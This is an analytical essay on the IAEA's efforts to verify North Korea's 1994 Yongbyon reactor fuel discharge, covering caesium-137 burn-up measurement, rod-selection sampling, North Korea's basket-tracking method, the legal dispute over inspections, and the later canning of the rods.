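If the whole core had been secretly replaced in 1989, catching up with the declared history would have been demanding but not impossible. In the declared history, the fuel has to gain 470 MWd/t between the 1989 shutdown and April 1994, which takes an average output of about 13 megawatts. A core loaded fresh in 1989 has to gain all 648 MWd/t, which takes about 18 megawatts, or roughly three-quarters of full power. The two histories also have to agree by the first inspection in May 1992, so the reactor would have had to produce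 the extra heat in the three years before that, running close to its limit. Replacing only part of the core would have been easier.

Later work has also not settled whether the fuel was replaced in 1989. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, still treat the years from 1986 to 1994 as uncertain. They adopt burnup estimates of 600 to 700 MWd/t for fuel that stayed in the reactor throughout and 500 to 700 MWd/t for fuel loaded in 1989. The second range contains the first, so any average burnup that fits the declared history could also fit a replacement.

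### From gamma rays to burn-up

Inspectors cannot measure plutonium in a used rod from its gamma rays, because gamma rays from fission products mask them. *Irradiated Fuel Measurements*, Phillips's chapter in a Los Alamos manual, gives figures for power-station fuel with a burn-up of 1,200 MWd/t, about twice the Yongbyon average. At that level, caesium-137 emits about five million times as many gamma rays as plutonium-239 does at its main measurable energy. The inspectors would therefore have measured the caesium, calculated burn-up from it, and used a reactor model to calculate the plutonium from the burn-up.

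Caesium-137 is a good measure of the total number of fissions in a fuel rod. About six in every hundred fissions produce it, whether of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, so the amount stays proportional to total fissions as plutonium builds up in the fuel. It absorbs very few neutrons, so little of it is lost while the reactor is running, and its 30-year half-life means it decays slowly. Its gamma rays, at 662 kiloelectronvolts, have enough energy for a useful share to escape from the metal.

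The detector's count rate *I* depends on the number of caesium-137 atoms *N* in the rod when it left the reactor:

$$I = \varepsilon \, k \, S \, \lambda \, N \, e^{-\lambda T}$$

Here λ is the decay rate, about 2.3 per cent a year, and *T* is the time since discharge. The factor *k* is the share of decays that produce the gamma ray (85 per cent), *S* is the share of gamma rays that get out of the rod, and ε is the share of those that the detector registers. Solving for *N* gives the amount of caesium. Hsue, Crane and colleagues (1978), in *Nondestructive Assay Methods for Irradiated Nuclear Fuels*, give the conversion from atoms to burn-up:

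$$B = 1.8563 \times 10^{-24} \times E \times \frac{N}{Y}$$

*B* is the burn-up in MWd/t, *N* is now the number of caesium atoms formed per tonne of fuel, *Y* is the fraction of fissions that yield caesium-137 (0.062 for uranium-235), and *E* is the energy of one fission, about 202 million electronvolts. Dividing *N* by *Y* gives the number of fissions, and the rest of the formula converts that number into heat. At 648 MWd/t, a tonne of fuel has formed about 24 grams of caesium-137, or 0.15 grams per 6.2-kilogram rod.

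For such a measurement, the operator lifts the fuel in front of a long, air-filled tube that runs through the pond water to a germanium detector. The tube must be at least three metres long so that the water shields the detector from everything except the stretch of fuel in front of the tube. Phillips reports that the caesium method gives the burn-up of single rods to within 1 to 4 per cent.

The Yongbyon rods were harder to measure than the fuel in Phillips's examples. A one-centimetre rod of uranium oxide absorbs 39 per cent of its own caesium gamma rays. The North Korean rods were nearly three times as thick and made of solid uranium metal, so the detector would mostly have registered caesium near the surface. To calculate an absolute burn-up, inspectors would have needed to correct accurately for this absorption, and they could in principle have calibrated the correction on British Magnox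 fuel. But comparisons between rods mattered most for the first-core question, and the correction largely cancels in those because the rods all had the same shape and composition.

Measuring gamma rays from the rods left them intact and could be done after the discharge. The alternative was to cut samples from the rods, dissolve them and analyse their isotopes in a laboratory. This gives more detail, but specialists told Christensen and colleagues that it would have been extremely difficult in this case.

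The measurements could not wait indefinitely, because the rods' magnesium cladding corroded in the pond. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) describes the cladding as extensively corroded by the time workers sealed the fuel in steel cans. Caesium dissolves in water, so a rod with broken cladding could have lost some of the caesium that inspectors wanted to measure, which would have made the rod look less used than it was. "Securing" the chosen rods therefore had to mean keeping them in good condition as well as under seal.

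### The burn-up map

Fission is fastest near the centre of a core and slower towards the edge, where more neutrons escape. In an undisturbed core, burn-up therefore falls smoothly from the centre outwards. The Yongbyon core was 6.4 metres across and its channels were 20 centimetres apart, so neighbouring rods were exposed to almost the same flow of neutrons. If they were loaded at the same time, they should have had almost the same burn-up.

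North Korea said that it had replaced damaged rods in 1989. May and colleagues, who clear up part of the confusion about the number, report that North Korea declared about 100 rods had failed and been removed. According to the declaration, 86 of them went to the Radiochemical Laboratory, and the others were too badly damaged to retrieve from the pond. The figure of 86 is consistent with the 90 grams of plutonium that North Korea said it had separated. If those rods had reached the 178 MWd/t that Christensen and colleagues calculate for 1989, they would have contained about 95 grams.

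A fresh rod put in during the 1989 shutdown would have missed the reactor's first three years. In an average position, it would have reached about 470 MWd/t by April 1994, 27 per cent less than the 648 MWd/t of the original rods around it. That difference is several times the measurement error. If North Korea's account was true, the map should have been smooth except for isolated drops where the operators had replaced damaged rods.

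If the operators had replaced the whole core, every rod's irradiation would have started in 1989 and the map would have been smooth, even at the positions of the supposedly damaged rods. If they had replaced half the core, the map would have shown drops at thousands of positions, probably in whole channels or blocks of channels, with a visible step wherever new fuel stood beside old.

If North Korea's account was true, a map of burn-up across the core would have shown irregularities where it had replaced rods. The map would have been smooth if North Korea had committed the worst violation, replacing the whole core, but also if nobody had touched the core since 1986. A smooth map would therefore have counted against North Korea only because it had said that it replaced rods. Christensen and colleagues argue more generally that fuel measurements need additional information, such as the declared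 exchange of rods, to tell apart two histories with the same total burn-up.

The operators may not have put a new rod in every empty position. Albright estimated that the reactor held about 7,700 rods before the discharge, some 300 short of a full load, and an empty position gives no reading. The inspectors would have needed a list of the positions that received new rods in 1989, preferably before they chose their sample, and they would have had to get it from North Korea. Even a false list could have been useful, because normal burn-up at a position where North Korea claimed a replacement would have needed explaining.

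An operator who knew about the test could also have tried to forge the blemishes. After secretly replacing the whole core, he could have waited until the new fuel reached 178 MWd/t and then swapped about 100 rods for fresh ones. By 1994 the burnup of those rods would have been lower than their neighbours' by the right amount. But he would have had to think of this before the inspectors arrived in 1992, and Christensen and colleagues write that the IAEA's skill at analysing traces surprised the North Korean experts.

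Some irregularities have innocent causes. Control rods absorb neutrons and lower the burn-up of the fuel beside them, and operators sometimes move partly used fuel to another position. Inspectors can predict the effect of control rods from the reactor's design, but to account for moved fuel they would need records, or at least a consistent explanation from the operators.

### Why the positions mattered

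A burn-up reading of 470 MWd/t is hard to interpret without knowing where the rod sat in the core. It might come from a replacement rod in an average position or from an original rod closer to the edge. Burn-up at the centre was several times as high as at the edge, so a 27 per cent drop could not be distinguished from the normal variation between positions.

Measuring more rods would not have made up for this. If the inspectors had measured all 8,000 and listed the results from highest to lowest, an original core and a complete replacement would have produced nearly identical lists. The lists would have differed only in the 100 or so rods that the operators had exchanged, and those rods would have been scattered among others with the same readings. A half-replaced core would have changed the shape of the list more noticeably, but the inspectors would still have needed to know very accurately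 what shape to expect from an undisturbed core, which a map would have shown them directly.

In late May 1994, North Korea offered to let the Agency sample rods from the pond and proposed a way to work out their positions in the reactor afterwards. According to Albright, the Agency replied that "without such identification, future measurements would be meaningless". This was nearly true for the question of whether the rods were the reactor's first core, but too strong for the amount of plutonium in the discharged fuel, which inspectors could estimate by measuring rods in any order.

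### Why about 300 rods

Christensen and colleagues explain that the sample had to be large because the discrepancy might involve only a few hundred of the 8,000 rods, so a handful of measurements could easily have missed it.

A random draw gives a sense of scale. Suppose that 100 of the 8,000 rods are anomalous and an inspector picks 300 at random. The probability of including at least one anomalous rod is

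$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{7900}{300}}{\binom{8000}{300}} \approx 0.98$$

The chance of missing every anomalous rod is the number of ways to pick 300 rods from the 7,900 normal ones, divided by the number of ways to pick 300 from all 8,000, or about 2 per cent. A sample of 100 would include at least one anomalous rod about 72 per cent of the time. If only 50 rods were anomalous, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 85 per cent of the time.

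But an inspector would still have to recognise any anomalous rods in the sample. A random sample of 300 would contain, on average, fewer than four of the 100 anomalous rods, and an inspector could identify them only by comparing each rod's burn-up with the level expected at its position. The calculation also does not cover distinguishing a full replacement from a declared one, where the absence of anomalies would be suspicious.

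According to Albright, the IAEA wanted a few hundred rods from specific locations in the core rather than a random sample. Choosing the positions makes the sample much more powerful. With 300 rods, for example, an inspector could take 100 that the operators said they had replaced in 1989 and two neighbours of each. If the declaration was true, nearly every group of three would show the drop, and if the whole core was new, almost none would. The inspector could also take some of the rods along lines from the centre to the edge, to establish the smooth background and look for steps between blocks of old and new fuel. The actual list of positions is not public, so these examples only illustrate what a chosen sample could do.

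Having the inspectors select the rods also protected the sample from manipulation by North Korea, which could have avoided the revealing positions if it had picked the 300 rods itself, and might have prepared the selected channels if it had known the list far in advance.

### How precise the answer would have been

A Los Alamos expert closely involved in the case told Christensen and colleagues that the caesium measurement would have given burn-up errors below 5 per cent if good calibration data existed. That figure agrees with the range in Phillips's chapter. From this, Christensen and colleagues estimated very roughly that the method as a whole would have been accurate to within 1 to 5 per cent.

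That estimate deserves some caution. None of the experts they interviewed would say how small a partial reload the method could have detected, or how accurately it could have measured the amount of plutonium removed. Little has been published about the planned procedure. According to May and colleagues, an IAEA task force recommended a set of measurements on the reactor fuel in January 1993, but the IAEA had not done such work before. After the crisis, Gryntakis, Alston and colleagues wrote *Verification of Core Fuel Irradiation Histories in a Light Water Reactor*, about measurements at a reactor in another country. The paper says that the IAEA had until then had no measurement technique for confirming the irradiation history of individual fuel elements when surveillance had failed.

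An error of 5 per cent in the plutonium estimate for the 1994 fuel is about 1.4 kilograms, but that error applies only to the fuel that was still in the reactor. The map's accuracy for the missing fuel would have depended on how much of the core the operators had replaced.

With a partial replacement, some of the original rods would have remained, and the difference in burn-up between an old rod and a new neighbour would have given the burn-up of the removed fuel. If the old rod's burn-up was 648 MWd/t and the new one's was 470, the removed fuel had reached about 178. Errors of 5 per cent in both measurements would make that difference uncertain by about 40 MWd/t, or more than a fifth. Averaging over many pairs would reduce the random part of the error. The inspectors could then have multiplied the removed fuel's burn-up by the amount of new fuel on the map to estimate how much plutonium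 had been removed. Half a core at 178 MWd/t, for instance, would have contained about 4.4 kilograms.

If North Korea had replaced the whole core, no old rods would have been left to compare. The map could have shown that a core was missing, but the amount of plutonium in that core would have depended on how hard the reactor ran between 1986 and 1989, and fuel loaded later holds no record of that. The inspectors would have had to turn to operating logs, reprocessing waste or the reactor's graphite. The rods were therefore best for showing whether fuel had been replaced and how much of the core was involved, and much weaker, after a complete replacement, for showing how many kilograms of plutonium North Korea had gained.

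Even so, a clear result would have been very useful in 1994. Evidence that the whole first core had been replaced would have shown that the initial report was false on the most important point. A map with drops at about 100 declared positions and nowhere else would have ruled out the theory that the operators had removed a large part of the first core. If North Korea was telling the truth, it had a strong interest in allowing the test. Its refusal is some evidence that it was not, though it also distrusted the Agency and was holding the rods back to bargain with.

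### Dating rods without their positions

If inspectors could have reliably determined a rod's age from that rod alone, they would not have needed the map. Fission produces many isotopes that decay at different rates, and their proportions do depend on when the fissions took place.

The two histories are hard to tell apart because they have the same total heat and the same output from May 1992 onwards. The amount of a long-lived isotope such as caesium-137 mainly reflects the total heat. If output was steady within each period, fuel loaded in 1989 would have held only about 2 per cent more caesium-137 at shutdown than fuel loaded in 1986. The amount of an isotope that decays within weeks reflects only the final months, when output was the same in both histories. Isotopes with half-lives of around a year are more promising. Christensen and colleagues note that the amounts of ruthenium-106 and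 cerium-144 would have differed between the histories, though by too little for an antineutrino detector to register reliably.

A gamma-ray measurement on a single rod is more sensitive. Again assuming steady output, the ratio of cerium-144 to caesium-137 at shutdown is about 8 per cent higher for fuel loaded in 1989. The difference would be about the same wherever the rod had been in the core, because moving a rod towards the centre raises the amounts of both isotopes together. In principle, inspectors could therefore use this test without knowing the rod's position.

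In practice, 8 per cent is a small margin. Phillips reports that, for whole fuel assemblies, caesium-based readings differ from declared burn-up by 4 to 8 per cent under most conditions. Averaging many rods would reduce random errors but not a calibration error. The prediction also requires a good record of the reactor's power in its last few years, since an undeclared three-month outage in 1993 would shift the ratio by nearly as much as a secret core. North Korea had supplied few records, and satellite pictures of steam from the cooling tower gave only a rough history. The Agency would also have had to measure the cerium soon, because half of it decays about every nine months.

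*Determining Reactor Flux from Xenon-136 and Cesium-135 in Spent Fuel* (Hayes and Jungman, 2012) describes another way to find how long a fuel rod was irradiated. Fission produces xenon-135, which either decays to caesium-135 with a half-life of about nine hours or absorbs a neutron and becomes xenon-136. Absorption is more common when the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a given area each second, is higher, so the ratio of caesium-135 to caesium-137 indicates the flux. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 indicates the fluence, the total number of neutrons that crossed that area while the fuel was in the reactor. Dividing fluence by flux gives the irradiation time. A rod at the edge of the core has both a lower flux and a lower fluence than one at the centre, so their irradiation times should match.

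The caesium method works best in reactors with a much higher flux than Yongbyon's. Hayes and Jungman find that the caesium ratio varies by a factor of 50 across the range of fluxes they studied, but hardly changes near the bottom of that range, at about 10<sup>12</sup> neutrons per square centimetre per second. At 20 megawatts, the average flux in the Yongbyon fuel would have been only a little above that. By their formula, raising the flux there by 40 per cent changes the ratio by about 4 per cent. Good laboratories can measure the ratio to 1 per cent, so the method might still be useful, especially for rods from the centre. But it requires cutting and dissolving fuel. It also requires correcting for the decay of caesium-137, which can't be done without knowing the fuel's age, the very point in dispute.

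A more basic objection is that dividing fluence by flux shows how long the reactor ran, but not when. If the operators made up for a secret refuelling by running the reactor on more days at the same power, a rod loaded in 1989 could have the same flux, fluence and running time as a rod loaded in 1986 that had sat through long shutdowns. American officials believed the reactor had run badly in its early years, which would produce this ambiguity.

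Work on very lightly irradiated fuel supports the same conclusion. Jaffke, Byerly and colleagues (2017), in *Developing diagnostic tools for low-burnup reactor samples*, tested dating methods on archived samples of natural uranium at Los Alamos. Two of the usual dating ratios, americium-241 to plutonium-241 and caesium-134 to caesium-137, did not work because the fuel had formed too little of the isotopes involved. They instead used longer-lived fission products. Rearranging the periods of running and shutdown changed the final amounts of these products by no more than about 1 per cent, with one exception. That helped them find the total time the samples had spent decaying, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to reconstruct when a reactor ran. An average Yongbyon rod had absorbed several times as many neutrons as their samples, so the usual ratios would have worked somewhat better there.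 Still, plutonium-241 forms mostly late in a rod's life, when the two histories were already alike.

Newer methods fit several isotope ratios at once. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) built a statistical model, covering Magnox reactors, that estimates burn-up, time since irradiation and average power density from a simulated waste sample. Of these, average power density should differ between the two Yongbyon histories. But when Jung and colleagues simulated waste from the Yongbyon reactor in their 2025 study, the eight ratios they selected were sensitive to burn-up but hardly at all to the time since discharge. This does not rule out dating a rod, because mixed waste from several cores is harder to interpret than a single rod, and a different choice of isotopes might work better. But it suggests that at such low burn-ups the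 amount of irradiation is much easier to recover than its date.

Isotope ratios might therefore have added some evidence about the first-core question if the Agency had obtained samples quickly and had trustworthy power records. They could not have replaced the map, which relied on large differences between neighbouring rods and did not depend on an accurate record of when the reactor had run.

In 2001 the discharged fuel was still at Yongbyon, sealed in cans. May and colleagues recommended measuring its neutron emissions, which come largely from plutonium-240 and so allow an estimate of the total plutonium. They warned that it would be difficult to infer the reactor's history from this measurement alone, but thought the operators' log books would help. In 2003 North Korea restarted the reactor and reprocessed the fuel, leaving no rods from the 1994 core to measure.

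## North Korea's alternative method and why the IAEA rejected it

In May 1994 North Korea maintained that the discharge was destroying no evidence. It would not let inspectors select fuel rods, but it said its operators were unloading the core in a way that would let anyone work out later where each rod had been. If the method worked, the IAEA had lost very little. An IAEA team visiting Pyongyang late that month asked for a written description, and on 27 May North Korea provided three pages, which the IAEA later circulated to its members.

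### The method on paper

The operators emptied the core one group of channels at a time. They put forty rods from four channels into each metal basket and placed it at an assigned spot in the storage pond. At that rate, the 812 channels would fill 203 baskets, which agrees with the figure of about 200 that *North Korea's Corroding Fuel* (Albright, 1994) attributes to Western experts. The operators recorded each basket's number, its location, and how many rods came from each channel. The records would therefore trace a rod to a set of four channels, but not to a specific channel or a height within it.

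The rest would come later, once North Korea accepted full inspections again. Inspectors would measure the gamma rays near the top and bottom of every rod in a basket. They would also need a calculation of how the neutron flux varied along the four channels, and so how much irradiation a rod at each height should have received. Matching the readings to the calculation would show each rod's original position. North Korea conceded that this took more measuring than selecting rods from the core, but called it the "solely rational and reasonable method" in its circumstances. It said that experiments "in the dry and wet conditions" had proved the method, but gave no results.

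In his letter of 6 June, which the IAEA also circulated, Pak Yong Nam claimed that the operators were recording the sequence of rods within each channel as well. If the operators could already tell which rod came from which height, the gamma measurements would have been unnecessary. Neither document mentions serial numbers on the rods, so it may have been impossible to match a written sequence to forty loose rods in a basket.

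The method also changed during the discharge. On 28 May, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the talks with the Agency had "supplemented and perfected" it and that the operators had immediately begun using the improved version. He did not explain the improvement. The operators had already removed almost half of the fuel by then, so the change came too late for the baskets holding that fuel.

### The IAEA's objections

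Pak's letter also quoted Blix's two objections, that the operators' records could not be verified and that nobody could reconstruct the core. Baroness Chalker, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that she fully supported Blix's finding that the proposal was "not viable" (Hansard, 1994). In his July interview with Whitaker, Blix added that the North Koreans had not kept "sufficiently orderly" records, and that even better records would not have been enough because "we are supposed to inspect, not to have trust".

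North Korea had asked on 2 June for a detailed scientific answer. In its September report to the General Conference, the IAEA addressed the method in one sentence, which said that it would not have shown whether anyone had diverted fuel in past years or whether the core was the reactor's first. North Korea also said that the Agency's team had acknowledged in Pyongyang that the method could work in theory. That is North Korea's account of a private meeting, but it is not implausible, since a method can work in theory and still depend on records that nobody can check.

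### Finding a rod's height

Neither side published a worked test of the method, but the reactor's dimensions allow a rough one. Ten half-metre rods make a stack five metres tall. The neutron flux is highest in the middle of a channel and falls off towards both ends, approximately as a cosine:

$$\phi(z) = \phi_0 \cos\left(\frac{\pi z}{H}\right)$$

Here *z* is the distance above or below the middle, and *H* is a little more than the height of the stack, because the graphite beyond the fuel reflects some neutrons back. With *H* at six metres, the rods in one channel would compare as follows:

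| Rod's place, counting outwards from the middle | Average irradiation, as a share of the peak | Difference between the rod's two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the middle | 99% | 3% |
| Second | 92% | 10% |
| Third | 79% | 18% |
| Fourth | 61% | 29% |
| End of the stack | 38% | 48% |

Each row describes two rods, one above the middle and one below it, whose average readings would be the same. Since a basket held rods from four channels, presumably adjacent, eight rods would have nearly the same average. An inspector using only the averages could sort the forty rods into five groups of eight but could not tell the rods within a group apart.

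North Korea probably proposed two readings per rod for this reason. A rod from the upper half of the core received more irradiation at its lower end, and a rod from the lower half received more at its upper end. This difference is measurable in all but the two rods nearest the middle. But the inspector has to know which end was up in the reactor, because a rod lying upside down in the basket would look like one from the mirror-image position in the other half of the core. Different fittings at the two ends would show which end was up, but the North Korean paper does not mention any.

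These mix-ups would have had a limited effect on the first-core question. The inspectors were looking for rods with about 27 per cent less burn-up than their neighbours. In an undisturbed core, mirror-image rods and rods at the same height in adjacent channels should have had similar burn-up, so confusing them would hardly have changed the burn-up map.

A more serious problem is that the method was circular. The inspectors needed to know a rod's position to judge whether its burn-up was normal, but North Korea proposed to work out the position from the burn-up. Suppose the operators had put in a fresh rod in 1989, second from the middle. By 1994 it would have reached about 67 per cent of the peak burn-up instead of 92 per cent. An inspector who matched that reading to the table would place the rod fourth from the middle, where 61 per cent is normal, and would miss the kind of anomaly that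 the test was meant to find.

The readings at the two ends could also solve this problem. The percentage difference between them depends on where the rod was and hardly on how long it was there, so the replacement rod would still show a difference of 10 per cent, not 29. An inspector could use that difference to find the rod's height and then use the average of the readings to test the history. North Korea's paper did not separate the two steps, but nothing in it prevented the Agency from doing so.

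The expected difference must still be calculated, which requires a history of the control rods because they change the neutron flux around them. North Korea had told the Agency that irradiation was lopsided in the reactor's first years, because of the control-rod pattern and perhaps impurities in the fuel. According to Albright, it provided no operating records to support this. The calculation would have to include those years for a fuel rod loaded in 1986 but not for one loaded in 1989. To that extent, the calculated distribution does assume when the fuel was loaded, which is what it was meant to help determine. The resulting error might have been small, but only North Korea had the records needed to estimate it.

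### What false records could have hidden

The objection that the records could not be verified is harder to answer. Gamma readings would have provided some check. Rods from the centre of the core had several times the burn-up of rods near the edge, so the readings would have shown if operators had swapped the records for baskets from those two areas.

A subtler deception would have gone undetected. If the whole core dated from 1989, the operators could have made it look like the original core with about 100 replacements by taking rods from channels nearer the edge, where burn-up was 27 per cent lower, and putting them in baskets of rods from nearer the centre. If each of these rods came from the right height, its average burn-up would be low and the difference between its ends would be normal, as for a genuine replacement from 1989. An inspector who had watched the rod leave its channel and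 sealed it would know where it came from, but could not establish this years later from the operators' logbook.

There is no evidence that the operators did this, and arranging it during a hurried discharge would have taken planning. But the Agency needed a test that would work even if North Korea was lying. Cameras in the reactor hall filmed the refuelling machine, and inspectors were present for most of the discharge, which might have helped to confirm the records. Blix nevertheless told Whitaker that the Agency had no way of knowing where the rods had been, so the cameras and inspectors apparently did not identify individual channels, which were only 20 centimetres apart.

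Even so, Blix's claim that later measurements would have "no practical value" was too strong. The ratio of cerium-144 to caesium-137 could in principle have identified the replacement rods even if no one knew where they had been in the core. Cerium-144 decays quickly, so the amount in a rod reflects mainly its last two years in the reactor. An original rod and a 1989 replacement beside it ran at the same power in those years, so they would contain about the same amount. Caesium-137 reflects a rod's whole time in the core, so the replacement would contain about a quarter less of it, and its ratio would be about a third higher. That difference is much larger than the 8 per cent difference between whole cores, so isotope ratios are more useful than a comparison of whole cores suggests. North Korea could not have faked the difference between rods by moving them between baskets.

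If North Korea's account was true, inspectors might have found about 100 rods with the higher ratio. If North Korea had replaced the whole core in 1989, they would have found none, and if it had replaced half, they would have found thousands. Changes in the control-rod pattern would have made the result less clear. As with a smooth map, a negative result would have counted against North Korea only if it had first declared which positions it refilled. The test also had to be done soon, because two years after the discharge only about a sixth of the cerium would have remained.

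*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that the IAEA still planned to measure the plutonium and certain fission products in the fuel rods, and that it thought some rods removed before 1994 might hold critical evidence about how the reactor had run. GAO does not explain why, but the likely reason is that the two possible histories converge only around 1992. A damaged rod removed in 1990 would have had noticeably less burn-up if it belonged to a second core. Albright reports that about 300 damaged rods, removed at various times since 1989, were in dry storage beside the pond. But to use them, the Agency would again have needed their removal dates, which were in North Korea's records.

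### The legal argument over selecting rods

North Korea's main reason for refusing to let the IAEA select fuel rods was legal. It classed the work as an ad hoc inspection, which the IAEA uses to check a state's initial report, and held that its "unique status" exempted it from such inspections. The classification was correct, since the IAEA said it wanted the rods to test whether the initial report was complete.

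It is harder to say whether North Korea was exempt. Its Foreign Ministry's April 1994 memorandum, which the IAEA circulated to its members as *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), relies heavily on private statements by American officials. It quotes Thomas Hubbard, a State Department official, as saying in December 1993 that the United States understood North Korea's unique status and wanted it to accept technical requirements for continuity, "not the agency's legal requirements". It also quotes a February 1994 message in which Gallucci described the inspections as a check that nobody had diverted material since the last full inspection. North Korea concluded that Washington had agreed that the inspections would not cover earlier years.

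If the quotations are accurate, North Korea had some reason to think that the United States would tolerate limited inspections for a while. But the United States was not a party to the safeguards agreement and could not waive it. The IAEA held that the agreement was still fully in force. It also rejected the distinction between continuity and full safeguards, arguing that cameras, seals and inspectors' visits give assurance only when used together.

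In May 1994 the Agency needed only to set the chosen rods aside under seal, and the measurements could have waited until the two sides had settled the legal dispute. North Korea already allowed seals and cameras on all the discharged fuel. The Agency would have learned nothing about 1989 from the rods until someone measured them, and North Korea could have kept refusing that. North Korea's own method supposedly kept later measurement possible too, but it would have left the proof of where the rods came from with the operators rather than the inspectors.

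The two sides gave conflicting accounts of their talks in Pyongyang. North Korea's Foreign Ministry stated on 1 June that the Agency's team had reached a "full understanding" that selection was unacceptable (IAEA's *Statement Dated 1 June 1994 by a Spokesman for the Foreign Ministry*, 1994). The Agency reported that the talks had produced no agreement, and it had asked for selection again on 31 May.

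### Safety, timing and the Agency's conduct

North Korea's Foreign Ministry also claimed that the refuelling was urgent for technical and safety reasons, in answers of 3 May that ambassador Pak sent to the Security Council. Blix told the Council on 3 June that in the Agency's opinion North Korea had not needed to start the discharge in May, and that it could have stopped at any time.

The known facts about the fuel support Blix. The reactor had already shut down, and its fuel was in dry channels. The operators moved it into a pond that Albright describes as dirty, warm and without adequate filters, where the magnesium cladding began to corrode. Damaged fuel does not seem to have forced the discharge either. When the operators found a damaged rod, they sent the whole basket to dry storage. About 300 rods, or seven or eight baskets, went there during the discharge, so the operators may have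 found fewer than ten damaged rods in the entire core, although Albright doubts that visual inspection caught every one.

The Foreign Ministry said that the operators had worked quickly because they needed "to determine the maximum efficiency of the refuelling machine". This fits the reports that the machine was new. It might explain a few fast days, but it doesn't explain why the operators continued after the Agency had warned that the evidence would soon be gone.

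North Korea's complaint about late inspectors has more substance. It said that it had not delayed visas for the five inspectors, and Yun Ho Jin, its envoy in Vienna, told reporters that the Agency had passed up chances to check the fuel (The Moscow Times' *North Korea Says UN Can Verify Fuel*). In its September report, the Agency did not answer the charge that it had held inspectors back. Because the inspectors were absent, none could confirm the records of the first baskets. But the main loss of evidence would have happened even if they had been there, because North Korea would not have let them select rods.

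Pak Yong Nam charged that the Agency had dismissed rod measurements in February 1993. This conflicts with the Agency's account that it called the selection of rods indispensable that same month. Both accounts could be partly true. Agency staff may well have said that measuring the rods would not resolve the inconsistencies, because these came from plutonium and waste at the Radiochemical Laboratory. Measuring fuel still in the reactor could show whether an earlier core was missing, but not how many times North Korea had run the reprocessing plant.

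### The question of intent

The documents show that North Korea knew what it was refusing. It had known the Agency's requirements for more than a year, had itself argued that the rods could clear up the inconsistencies, and rejected in writing each request to pause the discharge. No published document contains an order to destroy evidence or records how North Korea's leaders reached their decision, so claims about what they wanted are inferences.

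Some commentators infer from the disorder that workers mixed up the rods on purpose, and present this as fact. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* describes workers deliberately dumping rods into baskets "haphazardly". Robert Alvarez, an American official who visited Yongbyon in November 1994, recalls peering through algae and cloudy water at several rods "not so neatly tumbled into the metal baskets" (Alvarez 2003). His description casts doubt on any method that relied on the order or orientation of rods inside a basket. It is weaker evidence of intent, since a crew working around the clock to empty a reactor might have left the same mess.

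North Korea's refuelling was probably genuine. It had planned to refuel in 1993, and the fuel had been in the reactor for at least five years. According to the IAEA, a full replacement load of about 8,000 fresh rods was still in storage at Yongbyon in 1998, although a freeze had stopped fuel production in 1994. But a need to refuel would explain only why the fuel had to come out at some point, and the IAEA had offered three ways to continue the discharge that would have saved some of the evidence.

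A bargaining motive explains more of North Korea's behavior. North Korea repeatedly offered to allow measurements after a package deal with the United States, and on 12 May it offered to allow even the selection of fuel rods in return for talks. A method that left the history recoverable, but only with North Korea's help, would have given it something to trade later. American officials told GAO that North Korea later treated the delay in verifying its declaration as leverage to make the United States keep its promises. Bargaining is a weaker explanation for why North Korea kept discharging fuel after the Agency had said it would not accept the method, because the offer lost value with every basket removed. However, the discharge also gave North Korea a new bargaining chip, the 25 kilograms of plutonium in the fuel moved to the pond.

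A deliberate attempt to erase the evidence would explain why North Korea discharged the fuel so quickly and refused every compromise. It fits less easily with the offer of 12 May, unless North Korea expected the United States to reject it. North Korea could also have had both motives, erasing evidence and bargaining: a government with a missing core to hide could have used a routine refuelling to destroy the evidence while seeking something in return. The record supports the conclusion that North Korea deliberately denied the IAEA independent evidence, but does not establish that it did so to cover up a diversion. A government that had diverted nothing might also have held the rods back to bargain with, although it would have had good reason to look after the baskets in the following years.

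### What happened to the rods

The pond was poorly suited to preserving the fuel as evidence. Albright reports that, even in ideal water, fuel of this type lasts only about two years, or up to five in special canisters. At Yongbyon the baskets of fuel were stacked up to three high in water at about 30°C, twice the recommended temperature, and the operators did not control the chlorides and sulphates that speed up corrosion. Alvarez found that by November the filters were clogged, broken and heavily contaminated. The operators had added large amounts of lye to slow the corrosion, but he thought the lye risked opening pinholes in the cladding. Open Nuclear Network (2026) still counts corrosion during wet storage among the hazards of this reactor's fuel.

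Under the Agreed Framework, American contractors and North Korean workers began sealing the fuel in steel canisters in the spring of 1996. They took each rod out of its basket, brushed and rinsed it in clean water, and put it in a stainless steel tube filled with inert gas, which was then sealed and tagged for the IAEA. This work was the best opportunity since the discharge to measure the rods one at a time, and the last opportunity to preserve any connection between a rod and its four channels.

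The IAEA had planned to take its measurements at this stage. North Korea refused, saying it was premature, and allowed only a simple check that the rods were used fuel. The IAEA had warned in September 1995 that waiting would make the measurements less accurate and add significantly to the cost if it had to reopen the canisters. According to GAO, the shorter-lived fission products would eventually decay too far for gamma measurements to reveal the rods' history, leaving only the much harder option of cutting up corroded fuel for analysis.

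In *Presentations by David Albright*, Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on North Korea at the US Department of Energy, said in 2000 that the Americans and the IAEA had tried to keep track of which basket each rod came from. "North Korea constantly made efforts to mix this up", he said, without describing the efforts in detail. He added that some of the history had been lost during the canning, and left it to physicists to judge whether anyone could still reconstruct the core from a sample.

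Wolfsthal's account is one man's summary, but it counts heavily against North Korea's claim that it wanted to preserve the possibility of measurement. North Korea's method started from knowing which channels the rods in each basket had come from. Once rods from different baskets were mixed, even honest and complete records of the discharge would not have been enough to work out their original positions. The account is also better evidence of an intention to obscure the past than anything known about the discharge itself, because the canning was slow and the operators had no refuelling to finish. However, it concerns their conduct from 1996 onwards, and their aims in 1994 may have been different.

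The rods remained useful to North Korea for bargaining. In April 1998, with 97 per cent of them in canisters, it suspended the work. *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon* (Diamond 1998) reports that North Korea was protesting against continued American sanctions and delays in the new reactors and fuel oil it had been promised. In June it told the IAEA that the remaining rods were corroding and that it would have to can or reprocess them. The canning later resumed, and by the time it ended in April 2000, 7,924 rods had been sealed. The IAEA judged the quantity of broken pieces left at the bottom of the pond too small to matter for weapons.

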